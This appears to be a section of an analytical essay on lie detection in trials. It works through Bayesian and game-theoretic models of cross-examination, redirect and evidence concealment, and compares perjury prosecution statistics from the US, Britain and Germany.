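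A liar who distrusts his memory can write things down, but his notes may become evidence and expose a lie that questioning would have missed. Sanchirico calls such records cognitive artifacts, things people make to help them think and remember. Someone running a complicated fraud needs them long before any trial, to keep track of what to do next and what he has told to whom. He may then forget that the notes exist, lose track of the copies, or leave traces when he destroys them. The indictment of the American businesswoman Martha Stewart accused her of altering phone logs and then restoring them.

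Sanchirico argues that even if everyone reasoned perfectly, jurors could still miss lies because they would lack information that the liar has. A criminal chooses when and where to commit the crime, partly so that the detective will know less than he does. The criminal's mental limits reduce this advantage. Sanchirico thinks these limits have their most important effect well before any trial, when people who doubt they could manage a cover-up decide to obey the law. This effect depends on people knowing their limits, and some liars overrate themselves.

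### What it means to survive questioning

Jurors see only whether a witness's answers hold up. Sanchirico notes that the value of any sign of lying depends on how much more often liars show it than honest people do. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, uses the exposure rate, *d*, and the false alarm rate, *f*, to calculate the probability that the witness is honest. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 witnesses are honest, and that cross-examination exposes 30% of liars (*d* = 0.3) and discredits 10% of honest witnesses (*f* = 0.1). These rates are invented, though researchers have tried to measure the real ones in experiments.

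| Result of questioning | Honest witnesses | Liars | Share who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 630 | 210 | 75% |
| Fails | 70 | 90 | 44% |

With *h* for the share of witnesses who are honest to begin with, the general formulas are

P(honest | survives) = *h*(1 − *f*) / [*h*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)]

P(honest | fails) = *hf* / [*hf* + (1 − *h*)*d*].

A juror who is 70% confident in a witness should become only 75% confident if the witness passes cross-examination. If the lawyer asked nothing difficult, almost any witness would pass, lying or not, so the juror should gain almost no confidence. Failure is more informative, but even a witness who fails is nearly as likely to be honest as not.

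If cross-examination exposed 90% of liars, the share of surviving witnesses who are honest would rise from 75% to 95%. Cutting *f* from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise that share only to 77%, but it would reduce the chance that a witness who fails is honest from 44% to 7%. A lawyer who wants jurors to trust her witness after cross-examination therefore needs them to believe that it catches most liars. If she has just embarrassed an opposing witness, it matters more that they believe honest people seldom stumble.

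### Asking more questions

One way to improve a weak test is to repeat it. Suppose each question makes 30% of liars and 10% of honest witnesses slip, regardless of their earlier answers, and the jury disbelieves anyone who slips even once. After *n* questions, the jury disbelieves a fraction *d* = 1 − 0.7ⁿ of liars and *f* = 1 − 0.9ⁿ of honest witnesses.

| Questions | *d* | *f* | Survivors who are honest | Witnesses who slip who are honest |
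|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% | 83% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 89% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 97% | 61% |

Over ten questions, nearly every liar slips at least once, so the jury can trust witnesses who never slip. But two-thirds of honest witnesses also slip at least once, so most of the people who slip are telling the truth. A jury can do much better by disbelieving only witnesses who slip at least three times. It then catches 62% of liars and wrongly disbelieves 7% of honest witnesses, which is better on both counts than asking a single question.

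These gains require each question to be an independent test, and many aren't. If the lawyer asks ten versions of one question and Reed has prepared the answer, he will pass all ten or none. The true figures stay at 30% and 10%, and a witness who passes is still honest only 75% of the time, but a juror who thinks Reed has passed ten separate tests will be 97% confident that he is honest.

Differences between liars have a similar effect. Suppose half of them are well prepared and slip on only 5% of questions, while the other half slip on 55%. The average is still 30%, but after ten questions, 60% of the prepared liars have not slipped, compared with 35% of honest witnesses. Among all witnesses who have not slipped, the share who are honest rises to about 78% after three or four questions, then falls to 73% after ten, lower than after the first. By then nearly all the poorly prepared liars have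 already slipped, and most of the witnesses slipping for the first time are honest.

Honest witnesses' mistakes can also share a cause. A witness who judges distances badly may contradict herself five times when a lawyer asks her five questions about distances. A jury should therefore count these contradictions as roughly one mistake.

### How much detail to give

A lying witness can also lower his risk of being caught by saying less. *Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) models this choice. It builds on the verifiability approach, an interviewing method in which an investigator looks for details that somebody could check, such as a meeting with a named person or an act that a camera recorded. A liar wants to include such details because people tend to believe detailed stories, but each one gives the investigator something to disprove.

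In the model, a judge questions a suspect she believes is innocent with some probability. An innocent suspect always gives a precise statement, while a guilty one can invent a precise statement or stay vague. "I was asleep at home by myself" counts as vague because it is hard to check. The judge convicts anyone who is vague, since only guilty suspects are vague. After a precise statement, she can convict, acquit, or pay for a check, which gives the right answer with probability *r*. A suspect convicted because the check contradicted him also receives a penalty, *π*, for obstructing justice.

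The suspect scores 1 for an acquittal and 0 for a conviction, less any extra penalty. An earlier version of the model, in Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), has simpler formulas because it leaves out the mental effort of inventing a lie. If the judge checks a fraction *q* of precise statements and acquits the rest of the suspects, a guilty suspect who lies in detail scores on average

1 − *q* × *r* × (1 + *π*).

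He would score 1 if she never caught him. She catches him with probability *q* × *r*, and that costs him both the acquittal and the penalty. A vague statement scores 0. If the formula gives more than 0 even when she checks every statement (*q* = 1), guilty suspects will always lie in detail. To stop this, the penalty has to exceed a lower limit:

*π* > (1 − *r*) / *r*.

When checks are right 80% of the time, the limit is a quarter of what the suspect loses by being convicted of the original crime.

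Above the limit, neither guilty suspects nor the judge can stick to one strategy. If the suspects never lied in detail, the judge would stop checking, and then they would all lie. If they always lied, she would check everything, and lying would no longer help them. So they lie just often enough that checking is barely worthwhile for her, and she checks just often enough that lying is barely worth the risk to them.

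The next table applies the formulas to an invented case. The judge initially thinks the suspect is equally likely to be innocent or guilty. She scores 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for acquitting a guilty suspect and −1 for convicting an innocent one, and she loses 0.1 for each check.

| Reliability of checks (*r*) | Extra penalty (*π*) | Guilty suspects who lie in detail | Precise statements checked | Precise statements that are true | Judge's average score |
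|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 71% | 83% | 58% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 71% | 63% | 58% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 71% | 31% | 58% | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 38% | 56% | 73% | 0.81 |

Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 takes it past the limit and makes some guilty suspects stop lying. Raising it from 0.5 to 3 doesn't change how often they lie. If the judge kept checking 83% of precise statements, the heavier penalty would stop all of them from lying. But then every precise statement would be true, and her checks would never find a lie. She therefore checks less, until lying is worth the risk again. How often the guilty lie depends on when checking is worthwhile for the judge, which doesn't depend on the suspect's penalty.

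More reliable checks also make guilty suspects lie less often. When a check is right 90% of the time, the judge is willing to check even if fewer of the statements are false, so guilty suspects have to lie less often before she cuts back on checking. A precise statement is then better evidence, true 73% of the time instead of 58%, although she checks fewer of them. Making checks easier also reduces lying by guilty suspects. More reliable checks raise innocent suspects' average score from 0.75 to 0.89, because they are checked less often, while raising a penalty that is already above the limit leaves their score unchanged. Honest witnesses get no such benefit under the kind of penalty for wrong testimony that Cooter and Emons proposed, since nobody reduces the checking when the penalty goes up.

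The published model adds the mental effort of inventing a detailed lie, which works much like a penalty. If the effort lowers the suspect's payoff by 0.1, the limit on the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Above the limit, making lying harder doesn't give the judge better information, unless it becomes so hard that a guilty suspect wouldn't lie even if acquittal were certain.

Sanchirico's theory needs a qualification, because questions that merely tire a liar help only up to a point, while questions that make his answers easier to disprove go on helping. Unexpected questions probably do both, since an answer invented in a hurry is more likely to contradict the other evidence.

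The result about penalties depends on the judge deciding in each case how much to check. If a fixed police budget determined the number of checks, a heavier penalty would continue to deter lies. In the model, the penalty also has no effect on lying when the judge trusts suspects enough from the start. In the example with 80% reliability, if she initially thinks the chance of innocence is above 58%, she acquits after any precise statement without checking, and every guilty suspect lies.

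### How liars get round questions

Sanchirico considers rehearsal a poor defence, because a liar doesn't know what to practise and soon forgets what he learned. That is convincing for someone preparing alone, but a party's lawyer has usually seen most of the other side's evidence before the trial, and can guess many of the questions and put them to the witness in advance. A few such sessions could produce the well-prepared liars in the earlier example, who slip less often than honest witnesses. Honest witnesses can rehearse too, which lowers *f*, so preparation does not always favour liars, but it does make smooth answers weaker evidence of honesty.

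Lies that stay close to the truth, like Harris's, are a bigger problem for the theory. A lawyer gains little by testing his memory of a scene he really saw. She has to ask about things that would have been different if the light had been green, such as whether the cars on the cross street were already moving or why his brother braked. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein formalized a related idea in a 2012 model, which Ioannidis and colleagues summarise. In the model, a liar starts from the true answers to a questionnaire and can change only some of them to satisfy the listener's conditions, so he can fail if the conditions are well designed. But somebody has to work out the right conditions first, and there may be very few for a single false word.

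Honest witnesses often have poor memories, which counts against them when they are tested for consistency. Ioannidis and colleagues describe a 2021 model in which Philippe Jehiel assumes that liars have more limited memories than truthful people, so liars' fear of contradicting themselves over several rounds of questioning can lead them to reveal information. If honest people forgot just as much, a jury could learn nothing from contradictions. Sanchirico points out that most experiments on eyewitness memory used people with no stake in what they saw, whereas real witnesses usually paid attention because the event concerned them. This is a fair reason to expect Harris to remember the crash well. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of a passer-by who testifies two years later and who, after five hours of questions, will be as tired as a liar would be.

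The simplest way for a lying witness to avoid a difficult question is to answer "I don't recall". When Novak's lawyer asks about the bus, Reed can say this without inventing details that he would have to keep consistent later. To convict him of perjury for that answer, a prosecutor would have to prove that he did remember, and he has nothing to remember. But he can't answer every question this way, because he helps Harris only if he swears that the light was green. A witness who is certain about the light but remembers nothing around it may also look suspicious, but so do some honest people who were watching only the light.

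Ioannidis and colleagues' result also breaks down when honest people forget, because it relies on innocent suspects always being precise. Suppose, in the example with 80% reliability, that one innocent suspect in five is vague because he can't remember, while 29% of guilty suspects are vague on purpose. A vague suspect is then innocent 41% of the time. The judge in that example prefers to acquit whenever the chance of innocence is above one-third, so she would no longer convict people just for being vague. Guilty suspects would then have reason to be vague more often.

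## A model of questioning by an opponent who wants to win

In Ioannidis and colleagues' model, the judge asks the questions herself and wants the right answer. But in a common law trial, most hard questions come from a lawyer who wants to win. Fluet and Lanzi model what a court can still learn from such a questioner, and why it may learn less than if nobody had asked any questions.

In the model, a plaintiff and a defendant each decide how much to spend looking for evidence, and then how much of what they find to show the court. There is always one item of evidence, such as a letter, that points towards one side without settling the matter. Sometimes there is also a second item that does settle it. A party whose search succeeds finds all the evidence there is. Either side may hold an item back, but neither can forge one. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so if neither side shows any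 evidence, the defendant wins.

The difficult case for the court arises when the plaintiff shows a helpful letter and the defendant shows nothing. The letter may be the only evidence, or the plaintiff may be hiding a second item that would lose him the case. The defendant's silence reassures the court somewhat, because he would have produced that item if he had found it. The harder the court thinks he searched, the more his silence reassures it.

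Cross-examination addresses this doubt by providing evidence about whether the plaintiff held something back, not about the dispute itself. The exposure rate, *d*, and the false alarm rate, *f*, now apply to concealment instead of lying.

The defendant's lawyer chooses how harsh the questions are. Harsher questions trip more concealers and more honest plaintiffs, but each further step catches fewer concealers for every honest plaintiff it trips. The court sees the line of questioning and knows how often each kind of plaintiff would stumble under it, so questions that trip everybody prove nothing. The lawyer's best choice is the harshest line under which a failure still brings the court's confidence in the plaintiff's case down to 50%. A plaintiff who fails then loses, because he has to show that his case is more likely than not.

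### A malpractice case, worked through

Fluet and Lanzi's 2021 draft, *Cross-Examination*, contains a numerical example that the published version leaves out. Five patients in a hundred receive careless treatment, which always harms them. Proper treatment harms only patients with a particular medical condition, who are 2.5 in a hundred. Half of all patients have an old medical record that shows whether they have the condition. A harmed patient sues, shows the record if it is clean and hides it if it isn't. If there is a record, the doctor's side finds it 70% of the time and produces it when it shows the condition. This is how 1,000 harmed patients divide up:

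| Old medical record | Treated carelessly (should win) | Treated properly (should lose) |
|---|---|---|
| None exists | 339 | 161 |
| Shows no condition | 331 | 0 |
| Shows the condition | 8 | 161 |

Without cross-examination, a patient wins unless the doctor produces a bad record. The doctor finds the bad records of about 119 of the 169 patients who have them, so 881 patients win, or 88.1%. The winners include 209 patients who were treated properly: 161 who have no record and 48 whose bad records the doctor missed. The draft's error figure of 20.9% counts only these 209. Including the roughly six patients who were treated carelessly but lose because the doctor finds a bad record, the error is 21.5%.

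Now suppose the court allows cross-examination, and the doctor's lawyer can choose between a gentle and a harsh line of questioning. Every patient who is hiding a record fails under either line. Of the patients who have no record, 25.7% fail under the gentle line and 92.3% under the harsh one. While the doctor is still searching for records, the harsh line doesn't help the lawyer, because so many patients without a record fail it that the court remains 61.6% confident of careless treatment after a failure, and the patient still wins. A failure under the gentle line leaves the court exactly 50% confident, so the lawyer uses that line.

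About 179 patients then fail the questioning, 128 with no record and 51 with a hidden one. The 331 patients with clean records win, as do about 371 who have no record and pass, so 70.2% of patients win. About 120 properly treated patients still win and about 90 carelessly treated patients now lose, so the error rate is again 20.9%. Because half of those who fail deserved to win, ruling against all of them corrects as many mistakes as it creates. This replaces some errors that favoured patients with errors that favour the doctor. The draft compares this with a prosecutor in a 2011 model by Kamenica and Gentzkow, who arranges his evidence so that a judge convicts more often without being right more often.

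But the doctor no longer has a reason to search for a record, because questioning already catches every patient who hides one. The court knows this, so it stops treating the doctor's silence as reassurance and becomes more suspicious of all patients who show no record. For them, a failure under the harsh line is now enough to lose. Only the 331 patients with clean records and about 38 others win, or 36.9% of patients. The errors are 313 carelessly treated patients with no record who fail, 8 with bad records, and 12 properly treated patients who pass. Together they make up the draft's 33.4% error rate.

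The 92.3% appears to be an arithmetic error. The draft's formula for the court's confidence assumes that the doctor has stopped searching, but its result is correct only if the numerator keeps the old 70% search rate. With no search throughout, the court would be 50.9% confident in a patient who failed the harsh line of questioning, and he would still win. The harshest line of questioning that works trips up 85.7% of patients with no record. The correction changes the last line of the example but not the direction of the result.

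| Situation | Doctor finds existing records | *f* | Patients who win | Error in the draft | Error, all mistakes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 70% | none | 88.1% | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| Cross-examination added, doctor still searching | 70% | 25.7% | 70.2% | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| Doctor has stopped searching, draft's figures | 0% | 92.3% | 36.9% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Doctor has stopped searching, corrected | 0% | 85.7% | 40.2% | none given | 32.2% |

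If the doctor stopped searching but kept to the gentle line of questioning, errors would stay at 21.5%, because the questions would catch everyone the records used to catch. Errors rise instead because the court has become suspicious, so the lawyer can discredit far more honest patients and still persuade it.

### What redirect changes

Fluet and Lanzi don't add redirect to the malpractice case, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the patient's own lawyer can ask the gentle line's questions on redirect. Every patient who is hiding a record fails those too, so anyone who fails the harsh questions but passes the gentle ones has no record to hide. The court is then 67.8% confident that the treatment was careless and finds for the patient. The share of patients with no record who end up discredited falls back to 25.7%, and the error falls back to 21.5%.

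In the malpractice example, the patient makes no effort to find evidence, and the questions catch every concealer. The published model drops both simplifications. In its main example, the plaintiff is in the right half the time, the first item of evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and a decisive second item exists half the time. A court that saw all the evidence would decide correctly in 85% of cases. Fluet and Lanzi calculate results for two sets of possible questions. Answers to the second set more often suggest that the plaintiff hid something, whether or not he did.

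| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds it | *f* | *d* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | none | none | 76.8% |
| First set, cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| First set, with redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| Second set, cross-examination only | 76.3% | 13.3% | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
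| Second set, with redirect | 82.7% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

Both sides look for less evidence when they expect cross-examination. The defendant can attack the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding his own. The plaintiff has less reason to search because the evidence he finds is less likely to win him the case, even when he shows all of it. In both sets, the court decides correctly less often with cross-examination alone than with no questioning. A more skilful questioner doesn't help either. In the 2021 draft's numerical example, more discriminating questions lowered the share of correct decisions from 72.0% to 71.4% with one kind of question and from 72.1% to 70.2% with the other.

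Redirect helps because of the way a court interprets failure. Under harsh questioning, some plaintiffs fail badly and others only just fail. Those who only just fail are mostly honest, but a court that learns only that a plaintiff failed has to treat them all alike. The plaintiff's lawyer can ask the further question that separates the two groups. Let *K* be how many times more often concealers must fail than honest plaintiffs for a failure to leave the court at exactly 50%. Without redirect, the cross-examiner uses the harshest questions for which

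*d* / *f* = *K*.

With redirect, this has to hold for the last step of added harshness, and not merely on average:

Δ*d* / Δ*f* = *K*.

In the first set of questions, *K* is about 1.9 without redirect, and concealers fail 1.9 times as often as honest plaintiffs. With redirect, *K* rises to about 2.3, because the defendant searches harder and his silence is more reassuring. The cross-examiner now stops when one more step would catch fewer than 2.3 extra concealers for each extra honest plaintiff who fails. She therefore stops much earlier, and concealers fail about 11 times as often as honest plaintiffs. In the model, the plaintiff's lawyer need not ask anything on redirect, because the cross-examiner knows which of her gains he could undo and doesn't pursue them.

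Given the evidence that the parties have found, an opponent's questioning followed by redirect is as informative as questioning by the judge would be if she could ask the same things. This result bears on a dispute about American college hearings on sexual assault, for which federal rules issued in 2020 required cross-examination. Critics argued that it would deter people from reporting assaults, while supporters stressed the accused's right to due process. Fluet and Lanzi mention a proposal that the accused submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones. Their model supports such a substitute for redirect, but it can't show whether fewer people would report assaults.

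Redirect reduces the chilling effect but does not remove it. With redirect, the court does slightly better than with no questioning under the first set of questions (77.4% against 76.8%) and slightly worse under the second (76.0%). These differences depend on numbers that Fluet and Lanzi chose for illustration. They firmly conclude that a procedure should either bar questioning by the opponent or allow it with redirect or something similar. They also note that parties who expect questioning spend less. In the first set, by the model's cost formula, the two sides together spend about a tenth less on evidence with cross-examination and redirect than with no questioning. A society that cares about legal costs might accept a few more errors in return.

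### How much depends on a perfect court

With the evidence fixed, a court that reasons perfectly can't lose by hearing more questions, because it can always ignore the answers. Fluet and Lanzi show that it gains nothing either when the opponent is skilful, but she has to know exactly how the court reasons and push the questions to the limit. A lawyer who stopped short of that would improve the verdicts. In the malpractice case, questions that tripped up every patient with a hidden record and only 10% of the others would cut the error from 21.5% to 18.7%, even without redirect. The lawyer in Fluet and Lanzi's model never asks such questions because harsher ones win more cases. Real lawyers can't calculate a jury's threshold so precisely, and they will sometimes ask gentler questions than the ones that would win most often.

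Jurors can also make the error larger than the model allows. Suppose the doctor is still searching for records and his lawyer uses the harsh line of questioning. A court that knows that 92.3% of patients with nothing to hide fail those questions will still find for the patient. Jurors who take any stumble as a sign of deceit will find against him, and the error rises to 33.4% although nobody has gathered less evidence. Judge Frankel worried about this effect of skilled cross-examiners, but the model leaves it out because its court always knows how many truthful people the questions would trip up. But cross-examination may also help a naive jury that would not otherwise have wondered whether the plaintiff had left anything out.

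The court must also estimate correctly how hard the defendant looked for evidence. In the model, it can work this out from his incentives, but a juror who sees a silent defendant may not know whether he hired investigators or never looked. If jurors wrongly assumed that the doctor was still searching, the patient would not lose his case by failing the harsh line of questioning, and the doctor would have no reason to use it.

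In Fluet and Lanzi's main model, a defendant's lawyer who knows that the plaintiff hid nothing cross-examines him anyway, to suggest that he did hide something. A referee pointed out that this would be considered unethical and possibly illegal. Fluet and Lanzi also consider a variant in which such a lawyer asks no questions, and the court infers from this that the plaintiff hid nothing. The comparisons between the three procedures hold in this variant too. They also hold when the defendant knows from the start whether he was at fault, as a driver might.

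Redirect has its full benefit only if the plaintiff's lawyer is as skilled as the cross-examiner. In the 2021 draft, Fluet and Lanzi expected a less skilled lawyer to produce a result between those with and without redirect. This matters if one side can afford a much better lawyer.

### Penalties for hiding evidence

In the model, a plaintiff whom the court catches withholding information faces no penalty beyond possibly losing the case. Fluet and Lanzi justify this by noting that lawyers routinely advise clients on what to disclose. But in American civil cases each side can demand the other's documents before trial, and judges can punish a party who hides what the other side asked for. The malpractice patient might therefore have to hand over his old record if the doctor's lawyers knew to ask for it.

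A penalty would make concealment less attractive but probably wouldn't end it, for the same reason that some guilty suspects in Ioannidis and colleagues' model keep lying however heavy the penalty. It would also fall on honest plaintiffs whom the questioning wrongly discredits. In the published example with the first set of questions, this happens to 4.8% of honest plaintiffs with redirect and 44% without it, so a penalty would strengthen both the case for redirect and the chilling effect.

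### When witnesses can lie

Harris's lie could not occur in Fluet and Lanzi's model, because parties can withhold evidence but can't invent it. Bronston's true but misleading answer is much closer to the behaviour they study. They also treat cross-examination as a series of yes-or-no questions that the witness answers truthfully, and the pattern of answers may suggest concealment. A liar would choose answers that avoid that pattern, as far as his memory allowed.

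The result that cross-examination only moves errors from one side to the other should still hold when witnesses lie outright. It depends on a court that reasons well, a verdict with two possible outcomes, and an opponent who can make the questions harsher until a witness's failure leaves the court undecided. Whether the witness failed because he hid a document or because he invented a bus at the stop makes little difference. But the result assumes a lawyer who pushes the questions to that limit, so it gives reason to doubt that questioning must help without proving that it can't.

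The benefit of redirect is less secure because it depends on honest and dishonest witnesses answering friendly questions differently. If Harris can say that he was dazed as convincingly as a witness who really was dazed, redirect restores their credibility equally often. When the witnesses who failed cross-examination are evenly split between those who deserve to be believed and those who don't, restoring half of each group leaves the number of errors unchanged. Redirect then undoes part of the cross-examination without adding information. It would work better if the explanation could be checked, for example against an ambulance report.

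The claim that parties gather less evidence is the hardest to carry over to trials where plaintiffs can invent evidence. A defendant could still use questioning as an easier substitute for his own search. But courts will discount even genuine evidence, which gives honest plaintiffs less reason to look for it. Cross-examination that exposed many inventions and few honest mistakes could restore some of the value of genuine evidence, so that honest plaintiffs searched more than they would without questioning. Whether that would outweigh the chilling effect depends on how easy it is to fake the decisive evidence, which Fluet and Lanzi's model does not cover.

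An earlier model, in Emons and Fluet (2009), *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, does let parties falsify evidence at a cost. Two parties know the true amount of damages, and one wants the court to set a high figure and the other a low one. Each can exaggerate, but the cost of doing so rises with the square of the distance from the truth. A party who testifies alone exaggerates by one unit. When both testify, each exaggerates by half a unit, because the court gives each report half the weight. This halves the total cost of the falsehoods, though the parties must pay the fixed costs of testifying twice. In both cases the court works out the truth, because it knows how much each side will exaggerate and corrects for it. A party who told the plain truth would lose, because the court would correct his figure too. If the second party can respond to the first, the threat that he will exaggerate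 in return can make both tell the truth, though this is only one possible outcome. The court's success depends on knowing what lying costs, and Harris's one false word costs him almost nothing. In a later paper by Emons and Fluet on parties who pay to report evidence, the court may even do better by barring one of them from reporting.

Courts may also mistake fabricated evidence for real evidence. Yee (2008), in *Dueling experts and imperfect verification*, modelled two opposing experts before a judge who sometimes makes this mistake and sometimes rejects good evidence as bad. Each expert presents good evidence if it supports his side, and otherwise presents bad evidence that proves nothing. The experts therefore always contradict each other, so the judge learns nothing from their disagreement. The good evidence always reaches her, because it suits one of the two, but she may not recognise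 it. The verdict in the model depends on the quality of the evidence, not on the quality of the experts. Real experts may lie less than this. In experiments by Boudreau and McCubbins, reported in *Nothing But the Truth?*, competing experts told the truth often enough for jurors to improve their decisions, contrary to what game theory predicted.

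## How often lying under oath is punished

In the models, the punishment rate, *p*, is a known number. Official statistics supply only its numerator, the number of people the courts punished, which can vary greatly depending on the definition.

### Federal counts in the United States

Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range for each type of crime. One guideline covers perjury and subornation, which means getting somebody else to commit perjury. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline*, it was the primary guideline for 13 people in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Judges applied it to 18 people in all, including those whose main crime was something else. The Commission had guideline information for 62,097 of that year's 66,662 cases, and this was the primary guideline in about one in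 4,800 of those 62,097.

The count of 13 may leave out some people who lied under oath. The Congressional Research Service explains that a judge sentencing someone for perjury uses the guideline for accessories after the fact if it applies and gives a longer sentence. That guideline was primary for 73 people, but some of them helped a criminal in other ways, such as hiding him. The guideline for obstruction of justice was primary for another 114. Prosecutors often charge obstruction instead of subornation, which is getting someone else to lie under oath, because they then need not prove that the other person lied. Even if everyone in these three groups had been involved in lying under oath, they would total only 200 people, or one in 310.

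Counts by statute are also small. *Perjury generally*, from Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), lists two federal prosecutions and eight convictions under Section 1621 for fiscal year 2026 through May. TRAC's *False declarations before grand jury or court* lists two prosecutions and two convictions under Section 1623 through March of the same fiscal year. These partial-year totals may include only cases in which perjury was the lead charge. Convictions under Section 1621 probably outnumber prosecutions because some of the cases began in earlier years.

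The older figures are higher. Cooter and Emons report that federal prosecutors brought 161 perjury cases in 1956 and 1957 together, out of 56,859 criminal cases, and 87 in 1997, out of nearly 50,000. By these figures, the percentage fell from about 0.28% to 0.17%, because the number of perjury cases a year stayed near 80 while the total caseload grew, although Cooter and Emons conclude that the percentage changed little in 40 years. Perjury cases have probably become rarer since 1997, but it is hard to say by how much, because the older figures count cases brought and the Commission counts people sentenced.

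All these figures are federal. State courts hear most American trials, and state prosecutors bring their own perjury cases.

Federal courts usually sentence people convicted of perjury to much less than the five-year maximum. The perjury guideline starts at 15 to 21 months for a first offender, before any adjustments. In fiscal 2025, the average sentence in the Sentencing Commission's wider category of crimes against the administration of justice, which includes perjury, was 13 months, and the median was nine. A deterrence calculation that used the maximum sentence as *S* would overstate the threat several times over.

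### Britain and Germany

For England and Wales, ministers have given perjury counts in answers to members of Parliament, published in the official record, Hansard. Hansard (1997) has a series that begins in 1979, and another Hansard answer covers 1988. The Scottish Government's *Statistics for perjury charges* (2022) covers Scotland, which has its own courts. In Germany, state statistical offices, including the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg and the Amt für Statistik Berlin-Brandenburg, publish figures.

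| Place | Period | Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1979 | People convicted of perjury offences | 135 |
| England and Wales | 1980 | The same | 174 |
| England and Wales | 1981 | The same | 145 |
| England and Wales | 1988 | People convicted of lying in judicial proceedings | 84 |
| Scotland | Five years to March 2020 | People prosecuted with perjury or subornation as the main charge | 8 |
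| Baden-Württemberg | 2024 | People convicted of lying on oath | 1 |
| Brandenburg | 2024 | People whom courts dealt with for false testimony, sworn or not, and related offences | 59 |

The English total may not really have fallen between 1981 and 1988, because the earlier figures may include false statements made outside court, for example when registering a birth, which the Perjury Act 1911 also punishes. In 1980, English courts sent 50 of the 174 perjurers to prison immediately and fined 59. The Office for National Statistics noted in 2023 that the Ministry of Justice publishes convictions by offence for recent years in a data tool.

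It is not possible to tell from these figures whether Britain punishes perjury more often than the United States does. England and Wales had 174 convictions in 1980, twice the 87 American federal cases in 1997, despite a much smaller population. But the 174 convictions come from every criminal court in England and Wales, while the American figure excludes state courts. The Scottish count also excludes people whose main charge was more serious than perjury, whereas the Ministry of Justice includes secondary offences in some of its English figures.

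Germany would be an especially useful comparison because its judges lead the questioning, so a partisan lawyer's cross-examination matters less. But German law treats lying under oath and lying without an oath as separate crimes, and a criminal court swears in a witness only if it considers the testimony decisive or thinks an oath is needed to get the truth. The single conviction for lying under oath in Baden-Württemberg, among 77,030 convictions under the criminal code that year, therefore reflects both how seldom witnesses swear an oath and how seldom courts catch them lying.

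The Brandenburg count includes unsworn testimony, false written declarations and careless false oaths. It comes to one in 244 of the people whom the state's courts dealt with under the criminal code, about 20 times the share of federal cases in which perjury was the main matter. Much of this gap must come from the wider definition. Some also comes from the mix of cases, since immigration and drug crimes make up more than half of the federal total. German defendants cannot commit perjury at their own trials, because they do not testify as witnesses, and falsely denying the charge is not a crime. If they could, the gap would be even larger. Hesse's Statistisches Landesamt notes that the German figures leave out cases that prosecutors dropped and do not show how many offences people commit. The figures also cannot show whether judges or opposing lawyers are better at catching liars.

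### From a count to a rate

Calculating *p* requires dividing the number of liars punished by the number of lies told under oath, but nobody records how many lies are told. If federal witnesses told 1,000 punishable lies in a year and courts punished 13 of the liars, *p* would be 1.3%. If they told 100,000 lies and courts still punished 13 liars, *p* would be 0.013%. A fall in convictions might mean that witnesses had become more honest or that prosecutors had lost interest in perjury cases.

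The count can still show how few lies witnesses would have to tell for punishment to deter them. In the invented figures used earlier, Harris would be deterred only if *p* reached 4%. Thirteen punishments a year amount to 4% only if witnesses in the whole federal system told no more than 325 lies. That is hard to believe, since federal courts sentenced more than 66,000 people in a year and also heard civil suits. Using the 200 people in all three groups would raise the limit to 5,000 lies, which is less implausible, but many of those people never lied under oath.

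An average rate of punishment would also hide large differences between witnesses. Someone who lies to a grand jury in front of a prosecutor is more likely to be punished than Harris is in a dispute over a car crash. Witnesses also act on the risk they think they face, and a few famous convictions may make it seem larger than it is.

### Why prosecutors charge so few people

A perjury conviction requires a precise statement that is false. Under the Bronston decision, a literally true answer is not perjury, however misleading it is. During his impeachment, President Bill Clinton admitted that he had made misleading statements about his sexual conduct but denied perjury, as Cooter and Emons note. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal appeals courts let a jury convict a witness who understood an unclear question and lied in reply, unless the question was "fundamentally ambiguous",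 or too vague for anyone to know what it meant. One court has remarked that the meaning of "fundamentally ambiguous" is itself unclear.

The lawyer who must ask the precise question usually has no interest in a perjury prosecution. Novak's lawyer wants the jury to doubt Harris, and once it does, she has reason to stop, because another question might let Harris explain himself. A prosecutor reading the transcript a year later might wish the lawyer had asked that question.

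The two-witness rule makes falsity harder to prove. Under Section 1621, a court cannot convict on one person's uncorroborated word. If Novak's testimony that the light was red were the only evidence against Harris, Harris would have to be acquitted, however convincing Novak was. A second witness would be enough, and a camera recording or other independent evidence inconsistent with Harris's innocence might be too.

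Section 1623 has no two-witness rule. It also lets a prosecutor rely on two sworn statements that contradict each other so completely that one must be false, without proving which. Harris's roadside remark would not qualify, because he was not under oath. Saying "red" in a deposition and "green" at trial would be enough, unless he believed each statement when he made it. Congress intended Section 1623 to make prosecutions easier, but TRAC's counts for 2026 are about as low under it as under the older section. This suggests that the two-witness rule is no longer the main obstacle. Even without that rule, a prosecutor must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and few would try with only Novak's word.

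Both sections require proof that the witness knew the truth. Deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it, but prosecutors struggle to disprove a claim of forgetfulness. Cooter and Emons quote the law professor Franklin Zimring, who observed in 1999 that judges and juries discount such "convenient amnesia" but that few witnesses are charged for it. He added that nobody expects a new perjury case when a defendant denies the crime on the stand and the jury convicts him.

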